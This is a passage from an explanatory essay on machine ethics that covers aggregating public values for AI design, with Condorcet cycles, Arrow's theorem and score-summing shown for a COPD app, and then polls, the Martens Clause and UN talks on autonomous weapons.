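An AI system can't make these decisions for its designers, because it needs some version of them before it can learn anything. Baum compares this with women's suffrage in the United States, which at first depended on a vote among men. He concludes that following society's values is not very different from choosing an ethical theory, since designers must make similar moral decisions either way. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, likewise argue that combining people's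 views only moves the moral commitments, often to where they are hard to see.

Seth Baum may understate the difference. He acknowledges that letting the public decide at least reduces how much designers impose their own views. A team that publishes its three decisions and then accepts the result has less freedom than one that decides everything itself. However, a company or government could still try to change what people value before the AI system measures it. Baum's later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, discusses this danger.

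### A vote that nobody wins

Majority voting can fail even when everyone has a clear and sensible ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in 1785. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three priorities for the COPD app.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | Safety | Privacy | Cost |
| Patients | Privacy | Cost | Safety |
| Clinic managers | Cost | Safety | Privacy |

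Of the three groups, relatives and managers put safety above privacy, relatives and patients put privacy above cost, and patients and managers put cost above safety. Whichever priority the designers choose, two thirds of the people would prefer the same alternative.

If the designers hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, the order decides the outcome. Cost wins if the first vote is between safety and privacy, safety wins if it is between privacy and cost, and privacy wins if it is between cost and safety. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result without changing anyone's vote.

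Giving two points for a first place and one for a second produces a tie, because each priority gets three points. The cycle remains even if the groups differ in size, as long as each has less than half of the voters, because any two groups then form a majority.

The designers could ask how strongly people feel. Suppose the average scores out of 10 are as follows.

| | Safety | Privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
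| Relatives | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Patients | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Clinic managers | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| **Total** | **21** | **13** | **16** |

Safety now ranks first, but only if a relative's 10 means the same as a manager's 10, which nobody can check directly. Some people also refuse to trade a value for anything else. Baum points out that if two such people held opposite values, their scores would be infinite and the total would be meaningless.

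Cycles are not very common. If everyone ranked three options at random, a large group would produce a cycle about 9% of the time, and real opinions are usually more orderly. But in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always give a consistent order and meet a few reasonable conditions, such as not letting one person decide everything. Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by having people vote on complete designs instead of abstract priorities, because an app that is cheap, safe and fairly private may be everyone's second choice. Otherwise, they have to choose a rule and defend it.

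### Public conscience and autonomous weapons

For autonomous weapons, whether public opinion can create obligations is also a legal question. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed the Martens Clause for the laws of war in 1899. Under its modern form, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

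Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, argued in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons would violate the clause. Its evidence of public conscience included opinion polls, along with statements by governments, scientists and religious leaders. The campaign then commissioned the Ipsos poll in which 61% of people in 26 countries opposed such weapons. Of those opponents, 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Their reason makes the poll better evidence of conscience than the 61% alone, because people can also oppose a weapon over its cost or because they doubt it will work.

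The political scientist Michael Horowitz used two survey experiments with Americans, published in 2016, to test how firm such opinions were. Support for autonomous weapons rose when people read that other countries or armed groups might develop them, or that the weapons would protect American troops. He concluded that it was too early to claim that public opposition made the weapons illegal. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt had also objected to that claim. He argued that the clause applies only where existing law leaves gaps, and that existing law already governs how armies may use autonomous weapons.

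Some supporters of a ban also separate conscience from opinion. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a society learns what its conscience requires through discussion, scholarship, art and individual reflection, so a poll can't establish it. This partly answers Horowitz, because what people will accept when they are afraid may not be what they think is right. But it makes the clause harder to apply, since somebody has to judge when the public has reflected enough.

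Anyone who treats polls as decisive must also accept results they disagree with. In a 2016 survey by the International Committee of the Red Cross in 16 countries, 36% of people thought it acceptable to torture a captured enemy fighter for important military information. If that share rose to 60%, torture would still be wrong, and treaties would still forbid it. Likewise, a poll in favour of autonomous weapons would not show that they were acceptable. Polls are most useful for finding out which moral reasons people give, and whether they still hold to those reasons when they learn more or circumstances change.

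All three of Baum's decisions affect what a poll on these weapons seems to show. The 26 countries in the Ipsos poll did not include Afghanistan, Somalia or Yemen, where drone strikes have killed civilians. The choice of measure also matters, because a campaigner could cite the 61% while a manufacturer could cite the Australian survey, in which only 28% of people spent part of a limited budget on human-assisted decisions for a bombing drone.

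Governments also struggle to combine conflicting views into one decision. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for more talks on autonomous weapons, and three voted against. But the main negotiations in Geneva work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement that nearly all the others want. Supporters of this rule can argue that a treaty would achieve little without the states most likely to build the weapons.

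On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin work on international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that month, in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, that experts have two years to write a text. The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement.
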